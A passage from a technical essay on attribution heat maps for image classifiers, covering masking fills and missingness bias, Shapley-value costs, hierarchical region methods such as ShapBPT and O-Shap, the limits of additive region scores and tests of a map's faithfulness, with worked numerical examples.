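The outputs also depend on the colour used to fill the masked superpixels. When Rashid and colleagues covered superpixels in the indigo bunting picture with black, the outputs spread over the whole range. When they used each superpixel's mean colour instead, most outputs stayed near the top of the range. The surrogate therefore had different data to fit, although the picture and the network were the same.

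*IBO* (2024), a study of tissue images, compares common fills for masked regions. Black is easy to apply but makes unrealistic pictures. Blur removes fine detail but keeps the overall structure, so a classifier that relies on broad shapes or colours may still detect them. The dataset's mean colour is meant to be neutral. Two other fills are meant to blend in with the image. One draws pixel values at random from the image's histogram, and the other estimates them from the surrounding pixels and adds noise, but both can leave artefacts.

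Image networks are usually not trained on partly covered pictures, so the covering itself may affect their output. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle when random patches were replaced with dark squares, which resemble a crossword grid. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the network got the label wrong whether the missing patches were the most important ones, the least important or a random selection. A vision transformer did better, keeping its original label or choosing one that fitted the visible parts. It processes an image as a sequence of patches, so the experimenters could leave patches out instead of painting over them.

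This fault, called missingness bias, can reverse a medical prediction. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, trained a vision transformer on brain scans. It classified one scan as "tumor", both in full and when they showed it only part of the relevant area. When they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible, the prediction changed to "healthy". Across many scans, predictions shifted towards "healthy" even when the masks mostly spared the central patches, where tumours usually lie. A LIME map built on such outputs would credit patches that matter only because blacking them out distorts the network's output.

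They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on complete images:

bias = Σ_c p_masked(c) × ln[ p_masked(c) / p_complete(c) ]

Here c runs over the classes. In a constructed example, the model predicts "tumour" for half of the complete scans but only 10% of the masked ones. The bias is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.37. Some of this bias may not be a fault, because random masks sometimes cover the tumour itself, and "healthy" is then a reasonable prediction from what is still visible.

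Masking with the dataset's mean colour instead of black did not consistently reduce the bias. Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, a correction that needs little computation. It leaves the network unchanged and transforms its vector of raw class scores, z, into Wz + b. They fit W and b so that the corrected prediction on a masked image matches the original prediction on the complete image, preferably with a separate correction for each level of masking. MCal often did better than retraining the network on masked images, though retraining did better on the brain scans. With MCal, the regions that LIME and SHAP ranked highest also preserved the model's confidence better when shown alone.

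MCal needs the raw class scores, which not every commercial model exposes. With 1,000 classes, W and b hold about a million numbers, so they can easily overfit. The training target is also debatable, because it remains "tumor" even when the mask covers the tumour, and a fully successful correction would erase the effect that LIME measures. A linear correction of the class scores can't erase it completely. The resulting map also describes the corrected model, which may differ from the one in use.

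Inpainting replaces the hidden part of an image with generated content that fits the rest. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses a diffusion model to repaint the hidden part as the classifier's second-choice label, then tests whether the prediction changes to that label. It covers between 10% and 50% of the image, because beyond that the diffusion model often adds another object instead. LIME hides half of the image on average, so roughly half of its copies would exceed this limit. The diffusion model is less likely to add an object if it isn't given a label, but it might then restore a bird's head from the visible body. The prediction would stay the same, and the head would seem unimportant.

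None of these fills is neutral. Making the map again with a second fill is an easy way to find out which of its features depend on the first fill.

### What Shapley values cost

Shapley values avoid the flattening because completeness fixes their total. In the constructed example, each object region has a Shapley value of 1/10 when the object is split into 10 large regions and 1/40 when it is split into 40 small ones, so the object's total is 1 in both cases.

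Exact Shapley values are hard to compute. *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?* (Barceló, Cominetti and Morgado, 2025) builds on an earlier proof that computing them is about as hard as computing a model's average output over random inputs. For masked copies, this is the average output when each region is visible with some probability q. With k regions, 2k such averages are enough to calculate one region's exact score. The average can be computed efficiently for linear regression and decision trees, but the problem is already intractable for logistic regression. A network with a single sigmoid unit is a logistic regression, so an efficient method for neural networks in general is unlikely. Each average covers 2ᵏ masks, and we can only sample them.

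Sampling is again limited by the query budget, the number of times we can run the model. One random order of 200 regions takes 199 runs besides those for the empty and the full image, so 1,000 runs are enough for five orders. In the constructed example, the output jumps from 0 to 1 once in each order, when the 32nd object region appears. Five orders therefore give all the credit to at most five of the 40 object regions, typically 0.2 each, and nothing to the rest. The resulting map is badly wrong, even though its values sum to exactly the right total. Video needs still more runs because the number of regions grows with the number of frames.

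### Splitting regions where the scores are high

The main response to this problem is to start with a few large regions, see which ones score high, and use the remaining runs to divide those. The Partition Explainer in the SHAP software package does this with rectangles, which it halves along the longer side. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) keeps that procedure but uses regions that follow the image's colours.

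ShapBPT first builds a binary partition tree without running the classifier. Every pixel starts as its own region. The algorithm then merges two touching regions at a time, always choosing the pair with the smallest distance

dist(A, B) = clr² × area × √perimeter

until one region covers the whole image. All three quantities describe the merged region. For clr², the algorithm takes the difference between the highest and lowest value in each colour channel, squares it and adds up the channels. The area term keeps the tree balanced by making large merges expensive.

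In a constructed example, one candidate merge would form a patch of sky with 400 pixels, a perimeter of 80 and a range of 5 in each colour channel. Another would join part of a beak to part of a branch, forming a region with 60 pixels, a perimeter of 32 and a range of 60 in each channel. The sky merges first because its distance is about 270,000, compared with about 3.7 million for the beak and branch. In a test on 100 photographs, removing colour from the distance formula lowered the best overlap between the map and the object's outline by 24%, and removing the perimeter lowered it by 4%.

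Read from the top down, the tree gives a way to split every region in two. ShapBPT scores the pieces with a variant of the Shapley value that Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977. Let Q be the part of the image that is already visible and T the region under study. If T splits into T₁ and T₂, a pixel i in T₁ receives

Ωᵢ(Q, T) = ½ Ωᵢ(Q, T₁) + ½ Ωᵢ(Q ∪ T₂, T₁)

and if T stays whole, each of its |T| pixels receives

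Ωᵢ(Q, T) = [ f(Q ∪ T) − f(Q) ] / |T|

The calculation starts with Q empty and T as the whole image. At every split, the sibling region is either completely hidden or completely visible, and the two cases have equal weight.

Suppose, in a constructed example, that an image splits into A and B, and the model's outputs are 0 for the empty image, 0.7 for A alone, 0.1 for B alone and 0.9 for both. A adds 0.7 when B is hidden and 0.8 when B is visible, so it scores 0.75. B scores 0.15 by the same calculation. A has the higher score, so the algorithm splits it into A₁ and A₂, which takes four more runs:

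| Visible regions | Output f |
|---|---|
| A₁ | 0.50 |
| A₂ | 0.10 |
| A₁ and B | 0.65 |
| A₂ and B | 0.20 |

A₁ adds 0.50 on its own, 0.60 if only A₂ is already visible, 0.55 if only B is, and 0.70 if both are. Its score is the average of these, 0.5875. A₂ scores 0.1625, and the two scores add up to A's 0.75. Completeness therefore holds for every split, and B does not have to be split.

### How far a budget reaches

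Each further level of the tree doubles the number of regions and also doubles the number of situations in which the algorithm has to test each one. The cost of splitting everything grows as 4^depth:

| Depth | Regions | Model runs besides the empty and full image | All possible masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 170 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | 682 | 4.3 × 10⁹ |
| 6 | 64 | 2,730 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

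ShapBPT needs far fewer runs than an exact Shapley value, but 1,000 runs still produce only 32 equally deep regions. To use those runs where they seem most useful, it repeatedly splits the region with the highest total score until it reaches the run limit. If it followed a single branch, it would need 1,022 runs to reach depth 9, where a region in a balanced tree over a 224 × 224 image has about 98 pixels. So about 1,000 runs can give fine detail in one or two places, but not everywhere.

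If an object's outline coincides with a region near the top of the tree, a few splits isolate it, whereas rectangles need many cuts to trace a curved edge. The masked copies also show large connected pieces instead of a random mosaic, so they probably look less like a crossword puzzle.

However, the rule for choosing the next split can overlook important features. In the earlier example, the region with the beak and the branch scored below the plain plumage, so adaptive splitting would divide the plumage first and might run out of budget before reaching the beak.

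### How ShapBPT performed

Rashid and colleagues compared ShapBPT with several gradient methods, and with the Partition Explainer's rectangles and LIME at 100, 500 and 1,000 model runs. The seven tasks included ImageNet photographs with a ResNet50 and two vision transformers, object detection, facial attributes and defects in hazelnuts. Most tasks used between 274 and 621 images. They evaluated the methods with insertion and deletion scores, and by how well the highest-scoring pixels overlapped with an outline of the object.

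Averaged over the tasks, ShapBPT beat the rectangles on all these measures, and 100 runs were enough for it to beat most other methods. The main exception was ResNet50 on ImageNet, where the rectangles had a slightly better insertion score but a worse deletion score. Grad-CAM came close on overlap in that task. Participants in a small user study preferred ShapBPT's maps.

The comparison with the rectangles is the most informative, because both methods use the same recursion and budget and differ only in their regions. The comparison with LIME is less fair, because LIME had one region for every five runs, or 200 regions at 1,000 runs. Rashid and colleagues had themselves found flat maps in that setting in 2024.

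A real classifier may rely on the background, so one task replaces it with an artificial model that outputs the share of the object's pixels that are visible. The correct map is then known. ShapBPT beat the rectangles at every budget from 100 to 2,000 runs, and the rectangles needed far more runs to reach similar scores. But this model is purely additive, and the correct map is the outline of an object, which suits a tree built from colour edges. The task doesn't show how quickly ShapBPT would find a cue that colour edges don't mark.

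### Letting the classifier shape the tree

Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, also use Owen's method but build the regions partly from the classifier's outputs. Their method starts from small areas enclosed by detected edges. It then runs the model on each area alone against a mean-colour background and merges neighbouring areas that give similar outputs. This is meant to keep the levels consistent, so that if the model detects a dog in a small region, it also detects one in the larger region that contains it.

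Zhou and colleagues offer a proof that their tree has this property, but it assumes that the output for a merged region is roughly the average of the outputs for its parts, which real networks don't guarantee. A small area alone on a blank canvas is also about as unlike a normal photograph as a masked copy can be. In the constructed example with the 80% threshold, every part of the object would give an output of 0, the same as the background, so the outputs couldn't guide the merging.

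They describe the number of model runs as polynomial, between the square and the cube of the number of features, while Rashid and colleagues call theirs exponential in depth. For a binary tree, these are the same count, because a tree of depth d has 2^d regions at the bottom, and 4^d is the square of 2^d. For the 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, the square is about 2.5 billion model runs. O-Shap took 2.52 seconds per image with a ResNet50, so it must have stopped far short of scoring single pixels this way.

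On ImageNet photographs, O-Shap's maps overlapped with the objects better than standard SHAP's (0.338 against 0.278). But the share of the map's total score that fell on the object was practically the same (0.569 against 0.566), and SHAP's maps better matched boxes drawn around the objects (0.615 against 0.471). All three measures compare a map with people's annotations. Zhou and colleagues didn't test O-Shap against ShapBPT, so it is unclear whether using the classifier's output produces a better tree than colour alone.

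### A finer map is still a sum

Both methods make better use of a limited number of model runs, and ShapBPT's gain over rectangles with the same number of runs is good evidence that the shape of the regions matters. But both still report one number per region. In the worked example, A₁ raised the output by 0.50 to 0.70, depending on what else was visible, and its score of 0.5875 matches none of the four measurements. Splitting A₁ again would give each half its own average over eight such situations. The algorithm runs the model in all of them, so its measurements contain evidence that A₁ and its neighbours affect each other, but averaging removes that evidence from the scores.

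## What a sum of region scores cannot express

Three constructed models each take an image with five regions as input. The "all" model outputs 1 if every region is visible, the "any" model if at least one is, and the "three" model if at least three are. Otherwise, each model outputs 0.

| Model | Output with only region 1 visible | Output with only region 1 hidden | Shapley value of each region |
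|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Any | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Three | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

The models respond very differently to hiding a region, but they all get the same map. If we reveal the regions one at a time, the output jumps from 0 to 1 exactly once, when the last region appears in the "all" model and when the first one appears in the "any" model. A region is equally likely to come at any point in the order, so with five regions, each one causes the jump in a fifth of the orders. With n regions, each scores 1/n, and we can't tell from the scores whether the model needs all of the regions or just one.

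LIME and Integrated Gradients can also give the "all" and "any" models the same region scores. If LIME weights all masked copies equally, each region scores 1/2^(n−1) in both models, or 0.0625 for five regions. Only the constant φ₀ differs (−0.13 for "all" and 0.81 for "any"), and heat maps don't show it. Integrated Gradients gives each region 1/n in both models if, as the regions fade in, the "all" output varies smoothly as z₁z₂…zₙ and the "any" output as 1 − (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)…(1 − zₙ).

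Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, point out that attributions alone don't reveal interactions between features. In one of their examples, a model predicts bike rentals from the weather. If wind matters more on cold days, wind and temperature still get one number each, and neither number shows that wind's effect depends on temperature. They propose scoring pairs of features as well.

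### Duplicates and effects that cancel

A photograph can contain the same evidence more than once. In a constructed example, a picture shows three goldfish and a bowl. The model's output for "goldfish" is 0.6 if at least one fish is visible, plus 0.3 if the bowl is visible. The Shapley values are 0.2 for each fish and 0.3 for the bowl, so the attribution map ranks the bowl above each fish. But hiding all three fish lowers the output by 0.6, twice as much as hiding the bowl.

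The three fish scores add up to 0.6, but the reader has to know that they belong together. This is easy with fish and harder with a faint watermark repeated twelve times across a picture. If any one copy is enough for the model, each copy gets a twelfth of the credit, and the shortcut may not appear among the top regions.

A score of zero is also ambiguous. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) lists the usual requirements for attribution methods, and one of them is that a feature with no effect on the model's output must score zero. The converse doesn't hold, as another constructed example with two regions shows:

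| Visible regions | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.9 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.6 |

Region 1 adds 0.3 to the output if it appears first and subtracts 0.3 if it appears second, so its Shapley value is 0. But hiding it from the full image would raise the output from 0.6 to 0.9.

### How much of the output a sum can reproduce

Measuring R² at least shows that something is wrong. For the "all" and "any" models, we can calculate the best R² that any sum can reach. Suppose that k regions matter, that each copy shows each region with probability 1/2, and that all copies have equal weight. Take the "all" model first:

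1. The output is 1 in one copy out of 2^k, so its variance is 2^(−k) × (1 − 2^(−k)).
2. The best score for a region is the mean output when it is visible minus the mean output when it is hidden. This is 2^(−(k−1)) − 0.
3. Each zᵢ has variance 1/4 and the regions are independent, so the variance of the fitted sum is k × (2^(−(k−1)))² × 1/4 = k/4^k.
4. R² is the fitted sum's variance divided by the output's variance:

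R² = k / (2^k − 1)

The "any" model gives the same result. Its output is 0 only when all k regions are hidden, so it is an "all" model with 0 and 1 swapped, and hidden and visible swapped. R² is 0.67 for two regions, 0.43 for three, 0.16 for five and 0.01 for ten. Using more masked copies doesn't raise these values, and neither does adding regions that the model ignores. If a classifier needs ten particular regions out of 200, the best possible sum reproduces only 1% of the variation in its output.

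A sum fits less extreme rules better. For example, it reaches an R² of 0.70 on the "three" model. The values between 0.2 and 0.6 that Telnoff and colleagues measured on documents are therefore compatible with many kinds of interaction. A low R² means that the sum fits badly, but it can't be used to tell whether the regions are jointly necessary or interchangeable.

R² also depends on how much of the picture the copies show. If each region is visible with probability q, the formula for the "all" model becomes

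R² = k q^(k−1) (1 − q) / (1 − q^k)

With q = 0.9 and ten regions, this is 0.59 instead of 0.01. But the "any" model then has the same problem as the bird example, where the head or wing was enough for the label. With nearly complete copies, every score would almost certainly be zero.

### The Sum-of-Parts lower bounds

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) studies the smallest error that any set of scores can have. It focuses on self-attributing neural networks, which predict by adding up contributions from parts of the input. When each part is a single feature, the contributions for one input are an additive attribution, so the results also apply to attribution maps of other models.

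Their insertion error compares the sum with the model on one masked copy. If S is the set of visible regions and αᵢ the score of region i, then

InsErr(S) = | f(S) − f(empty) − Σ αᵢ |, summed over the regions i in S

They add this up over all 2^d copies and look for the scores that minimise the total. The "all" model turns out to be too easy for this test. Its output is 0 for every copy except the full image, so a blank map that scores every region 0 has a total error of only 1. They therefore use a polynomial with two terms. The regions form three groups of equal size, G₁, G₂ and G₃, and the output is

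p = (product of all zᵢ in G₁ and G₂) + (product of all zᵢ in G₂ and G₃)

In a made-up version with one region per group, the model adds 1 to its output if a bird's wing and head are both visible, and another 1 if its head and tail are both visible.

Minimising the total error is a linear program, meaning that both the objective and the constraints are linear. It introduces an upper limit β_S on the error of each copy:

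minimise Σ β_S, subject to β_S ≥ f(S) − Σ αᵢ and β_S ≥ Σ αᵢ − f(S)

Here f(empty) is 0, and the inner sums again run over the regions in S. Every linear program has a dual, a second program whose solutions give lower bounds for the first. In this case, the dual assigns a weight u_S between −1 and 1 to each copy:

maximise Σ u_S f(S), subject to Σ u_S = 0 for each region i, summed over the copies that show i

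The constraint makes the scores αᵢ cancel whatever their values, so Σ u_S f(S) equals the weighted sum of the signed errors. Since no weight exceeds 1 in absolute value, the total absolute error is at least |Σ u_S f(S)|. You et al. write u as the difference between two nonnegative vectors that add up to 1 in every entry, which is equivalent to this limit on the weights.

In the bird example, the full image gets a weight of +1, and the head alone and the wing and tail together each get −1. Every region appears once with each sign, so the scores cancel. The weighted model outputs add up to 2 − 0 − 0 = 2, so no set of scores can have a total error below 2. A score of 1 for the head and 0 for the wing and tail gives a total error of exactly 2.

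The Shapley values are 1 for the head and 0.5 each for the wing and tail. Their total insertion error is 4, the same as a blank map's. Most people would find the Shapley values more informative, so total insertion error is a questionable standard for judging maps.

### What is proved and what is fitted

You and colleagues prove a lower bound for each number of regions d. They don't prove how the bound grows. They solved the dual numerically for d from 2 to 20 and fitted the curve

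minimum total error ≈ 4.778 + e^(1.332 + 0.198d)

They present exponential growth as a conjecture based on this fit. Elsewhere they conclude that scores for single features are fundamentally unable to model high-dimensional data. But the error is a total over 2^d copies, and the number of copies grows much faster than the fitted total. Each additional region doubles the number of copies, while the exponential term grows by only 22%. The average error per copy therefore falls:

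| Regions | Masked copies | Total error from the fitted curve | Average per copy | Total error of a blank map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 17.2 | 0.27 | 8 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 45.6 | 0.011 | 32 |
| 18 | 262,144 | 138.5 | 0.0005 | 128 |

The last column follows from the polynomial. A blank map is wrong only when one of the two products is 1, which gives a total of 2 × 2^(d/3). The minimum can't exceed this total, so the fitted curve is too high in all three rows, possibly because it was fitted to every d up to 20, including values not divisible by 3.

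The cancelling trick settles the conjecture for this polynomial. Any copy that shows all of G₁ and G₂ but not all of G₃ has output 1. We can divide its visible regions between two copies with output 0. One shows the visible part of G₃ and a nonempty part of G₁, and the other shows G₂ and the rest of G₁. There are 2^(d/3) − 1 copies to divide and equally many nonempty parts of G₁, so we can use a different part for each and never use a copy twice. Each copy and the two it is divided into together add at least 1 to the total error, so the minimum lies between 2^(d/3) − 1 and 2 × 2^(d/3).

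The total grows exponentially, but the average shrinks towards zero. Neither fact is a good argument for or against the scores. With many regions, random copies almost never contain all the regions required for either product, so the output is nearly always 0, which a blank map predicts correctly.

### The error on the copies people care about

Examining particular copies gives a better argument. You et al. also define a deletion error, which compares the drop in output after hiding a set of regions with the sum of those regions' scores. For the "all" model with d regions, hiding one or more regions lowers the output from 1 to 0.

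In a constructed case, each of 100 regions scores 0.02. A random deletion hides about 50 regions, give or take 5, so the predicted drop is about 1, which matches the actual drop. The average error over all possible deletions is only about 0.08. But hiding a single region also causes a drop of 1, when the predicted drop is 0.02.

The average deletion error barely reflects this failure, because deletions of five or fewer regions make up only about 6 in 10²³ of all possible deletions, although they are the ones a person would naturally try. The scores also violate completeness, because they add up to 2. Shapley values, at 0.01 each, satisfy completeness, but their average deletion error is about 0.5, and they predict a drop of only 0.01 when a single region is deleted.

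You et al. conclude more cautiously from their deletion results that in high dimensions there may be no attribution that passes every deletion test. The 100-region example supports this conclusion. They avoid the problem by scoring groups of regions, and prove that suitable groups reduce the error for such polynomials to zero.

### The impossibility theorems

The failures so far have come from hiding whole regions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers smaller changes. It shows that, for a large class of methods, a user can't reliably tell from the scores whether making a pixel slightly brighter would raise the output, or whether the output responds to that pixel at all.

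Their main theorem has four conditions:

- The method is complete, relative to a single baseline or to an average over several.
- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score is the same as if its own function were the whole model.
- The baseline puts some weight outside the range of changes that the user is asking about. A black baseline usually does, unless the pixel is nearly black.
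- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Networks of ReLU units, which are piecewise linear, satisfy this if they are large enough.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are complete and linear. LIME generally isn't, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

A constructed example with one pixel shows the main idea. The pixel has a brightness of 0.8 in the photograph and 0 in the baseline. Each model connects the following outputs with straight lines:

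| Model | Brightness 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Falling | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Flat | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

With only one pixel, completeness forces the score to be 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 in every row, but making the pixel brighter raises the output in one model, lowers it in another and does nothing in the third. We could also give any of these models any other score by changing its output at brightness 0, without affecting its behaviour near 0.8. Linearity extends the argument to images with many pixels, because we can add functions of the other pixels without changing this one's score. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a version for groups of features.

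They state the result as a hypothesis test. The user wants to decide between two hypotheses, such as "rising" and "falling", and knows nothing about the model except its scores. Let h be the probability that the user rejects "rising" after seeing them. The test's specificity is the lowest probability of keeping "rising" among all models for which it is true. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting "rising" among all models for which "falling" is true. The theorem says that

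specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If a rising model and a falling model have the same scores, a user who sees only the scores must treat them the same way. Let h be the probability that the user gives a positive answer for these scores. Sensitivity is then at most h and specificity at most 1 − h, so their sum is at most 1. A coin toss reaches this limit, with 0.5 for both.

Sarpong and Commey summarise this result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is broader than what the theorem proves. Shapley values satisfy both completeness and linearity, and the theorem shows that a user can't infer local behaviour from them. The score of 0.5 in the table correctly measures a different quantity, the drop in output when the pixel is blacked out.

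### Does this happen with trained networks?

The theorem is a worst-case result, so one suitable pair of models is enough to prove it, and training might never produce such a pair. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem is more common than the proof requires.

Consider the family of simple models f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. With a suitable baseline, the sign of the score at x = 1 disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. The slope in this family is usually negative, so the score should be compared with always answering "falling". For n = 2, a user who relied on the score would be wrong at least 28.6% of the time, and one who always answered "falling" would be wrong 30.9% of the time.

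Experiments from 2022 tested whether a feature's score could predict if increasing the feature would raise a network's output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They covered five tabular datasets and three sets of small images (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). Ten networks were trained on each dataset, and 20 test examples were explained per network. The predictions were checked against how the output changed when one feature at a time was varied by up to 10% of its range.

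SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better on the tabular data. Every method was close to random guessing on the images.

We can't conclude much about region maps from the image results, because the features were single pixels, ten per image, and LIME added noise to the pixels instead of hiding superpixels. Few people who look at a heat map want to know what happens if one pixel gets 10% brighter. The results are more relevant to someone who plans to change an input slightly and use the scores to predict the direction of the effect.

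Researchers also misread zero scores in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. Their theorem shows that a value near zero doesn't guarantee this.

Gradients do better for very small changes, because a smooth model is nearly linear over them. How small the changes must be depends on the model, and a gradient at one point doesn't show this. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a broader negative result in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced it. By that standard, gradients are uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, and SHAP is uninformative even if the user knows only that the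 model is a decision tree. Explanations can become informative when the user knows enough about the model to make stronger assumptions.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs that answer it. For the question of whether the output responds to a feature, they analyse a simple test. It picks n random values of the feature within a range δ, runs the model on each, and reports a response if any output exceeds a threshold ε. The output for the original input is set to 0 here, and the model must be L-Lipschitz, meaning that its output changes by at most L times the change in the input. The test never reports a response where there is none, and it detects a real one with a probability of at least

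1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs are enough for a 92% chance of detection. The impossibility theorem still applies to complete and linear scores if we assume the model is Lipschitz, because its proof also works for Lipschitz models.

The number of model runs needed rises steeply with the number of features, since the right combination of values may be rare. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%. That many are needed to search all small changes to the ten pixels and guarantee this rate even for the least favourable model. A developer who only wants to know what happens when the watermark disappears can cover it and run the model once more.

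This comparison is a little unfair to attribution maps, because the developer in this example already suspects the watermark. A map can help a developer decide where to look before they suspect anything in particular.

### Attributions as summaries

Additive scores can be defended as summaries that were never meant to reproduce the model. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) gives this view a formal basis by treating an explanation algorithm as a statistic of a function. The algorithm takes a complicated function, a data distribution and one input, and returns a short list of numbers. A mean similarly summarises a distribution, and we don't call it wrong because we can't recover the distribution from it. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) makes a similar distinction between a surrogate, which can predict the output for a new input, and a list of attributions,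 which can't do so by itself.

This defence of Shapley values is reasonable, because in all three five-region models each region raises the output by 0.2 on average over random orders. It fits less well with how researchers introduced the methods. Lundberg and Lee wanted the sum to match the model on masked copies close to the full image. LIME's scores come from a surrogate, so it is fair to judge them by how well that surrogate fits.

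If we accept the defence, region scores still have several uses. A developer can use Shapley values to divide the output among regions, as long as they want each region's average effect when regions are added in random orders. They can also compare the background's share of the credit in two versions of a classifier, provided that the regions and the fill stay the same. High-scoring regions are sensible candidates for direct tests, although an important region can score low if another region duplicates it or its effects cancel out.

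The defence doesn't justify claims about how the model's output would change if this particular image were altered. From the scores alone, a user can't conclude that hiding a region would lower the output by that region's score, that a region with a score of zero doesn't matter, or that two high-scoring regions are both necessary. Many people look at heat maps to draw such conclusions.

An attribution map is also hard to interpret without knowing how the method hides regions and which masked copies it averages over. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. This disagreement isn't a contradiction if the methods summarise different quantities.

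The summary would be much less ambiguous if it also gave two numbers for each region: how much adding the region to an empty image raises the model's output, and how much removing it from the full image lowers the output. For 50 regions, this takes 100 runs, plus one each for the empty and full images. The numbers are 0 and 1 in the "all" model and 1 and 0 in the "any" model. In the aquarium, adding each goldfish to an empty image raises the output by 0.6, but removing it from the full image doesn't lower the output, which suggests that something else in the picture provides the same evidence. In the "three" model, both numbers are 0 although each region scores 0.2, so the region must matter in combinations that these runs don't test.

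## Checking a finished map against the model

A heat map looks much the same whether or not it describes the model, so it needs testing. A sensible order is to start with the checks that only need more model runs, then randomise the network's weights, and retrain last because that takes the most compute.

### R² on new masked copies

R² is informative only on masked copies left out of the fit. A regression with many unknowns also fits noise, which raises R² on the copies used to fit it. If the model's outputs were pure noise, an unweighted least-squares fit with k regions and n copies would have an average R² of k/(n − 1) on those copies. For 1,000 copies, that is 0.05 with 50 regions and 0.20 with 200. On new copies, the 200-region fit would score about −0.25, which is worse than predicting the mean.

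The check is to make another 200 or so masked copies with the same fill, predict the model's outputs on them from the region scores, and compute R² for those predictions. If R² is high on the old copies and low on the new ones, there were too few old copies for the number of regions. If it is low on both even with plenty of copies, the model's response isn't close to a sum of separate region effects, and more copies won't help.

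A related measure is infidelity, which Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, include among the criteria they compare. Applied to regions, it is

infidelity = average of ( Σ φᵢ over the hidden regions − [ f(full input) − f(masked copy) ] )²

This measure is the deletion error from the previous section, squared and averaged over masked copies. It tests the sizes of the scores, as R² does, but it isn't divided by the variation in the output, so a value of 0.01 can be good for one model and bad for another.

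A high R² on new copies does not rule out two faults. Contributions can cancel inside a region, as with the beak and the branch, where R² was exactly 1. If black patches lead the network to predict a crossword puzzle, a good surrogate will also reproduce that error.

### Rank correlation between repeated runs

LIME and Kernel SHAP draw their masks at random, so the scores differ somewhat between runs. To see how much of the ranking is due to chance, one can repeat the run five or ten times with new masks and compute the rank correlation between the score lists. Telnoff and colleagues found an average of 0.43 for Quickshift regions on documents, which is a clear failure. The remedy is to use more masked copies or fewer regions.

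A low rank correlation between two runs can also be harmless. Suppose five of 50 regions have large scores and the other 45 have scores near zero. If two runs agree exactly on the top five but order the rest at random, their rank correlation averages only 0.27. The top few regions are therefore worth comparing separately.

High agreement between repeated runs proves less than low agreement, because a method can be repeatable without reflecting the model. Integrated Gradients returns the same map every time because it uses no random masks, but a program that ignored the model and highlighted the middle of every picture would be just as repeatable.

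### Insertion and deletion against a random ranking

An insertion score of 0.6 means little on its own, because some models reach 0.6 with any ordering of the regions. The natural comparison is with random orderings of the same regions, using the same image and fill. For 50 regions, 20 random orderings take about 1,000 model runs. The same runs give both insertion and deletion scores, because inserting regions in one order produces the same masked images as deleting them in the reverse order. If the map doesn't clearly beat the random orderings, this test hasn't shown that its ranking is better than a random one.

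The random order should also be a fair baseline. *Transparency Techniques for Neural Networks trained on Writer Identification and Writer Verification* (2025) makes this comparison on scans of handwriting and alters only the black pixels. If it also altered blank paper, most randomly chosen pixels would be paper, and any map that marked the ink would probably beat the random order.

Even with a random baseline, these scores can mislead, partly because they use only the ranking and ignore the sizes of the attributions. Some versions also ignore the sign. *FRInGe* (2026), for example, ranks each pixel by the largest absolute attribution among its three colour channels, so strong evidence against the label ranks near the top alongside strong evidence for it.

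Scores also depend on what replaces the missing pixels. *FRInGe* uses a local average, taken over a window 23 pixels wide for a 224 × 224 image. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses the mean of each colour channel for its insertion scores, but estimates the missing pixels with ROAD when it keeps only the top 10% or 20%. Insertion scores from the two papers therefore can't be compared, even for the same network.

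Deletion has a further bias. You and colleagues point out that it measures how fast the output falls, which favours models that use few features, however faithful the map is. Here are three constructed models with ten regions each, all explained by a correct ranking:

| Model | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs 1 if region 1 is visible | 0.95 | 0.05 |
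| Adds 0.1 for each visible region | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Outputs 1 if any region is visible | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The last model gets the worst deletion score in the table, 0.95, because its input contains nine spare copies of the evidence it uses. No ranking could do better, and a random order gets the same score.

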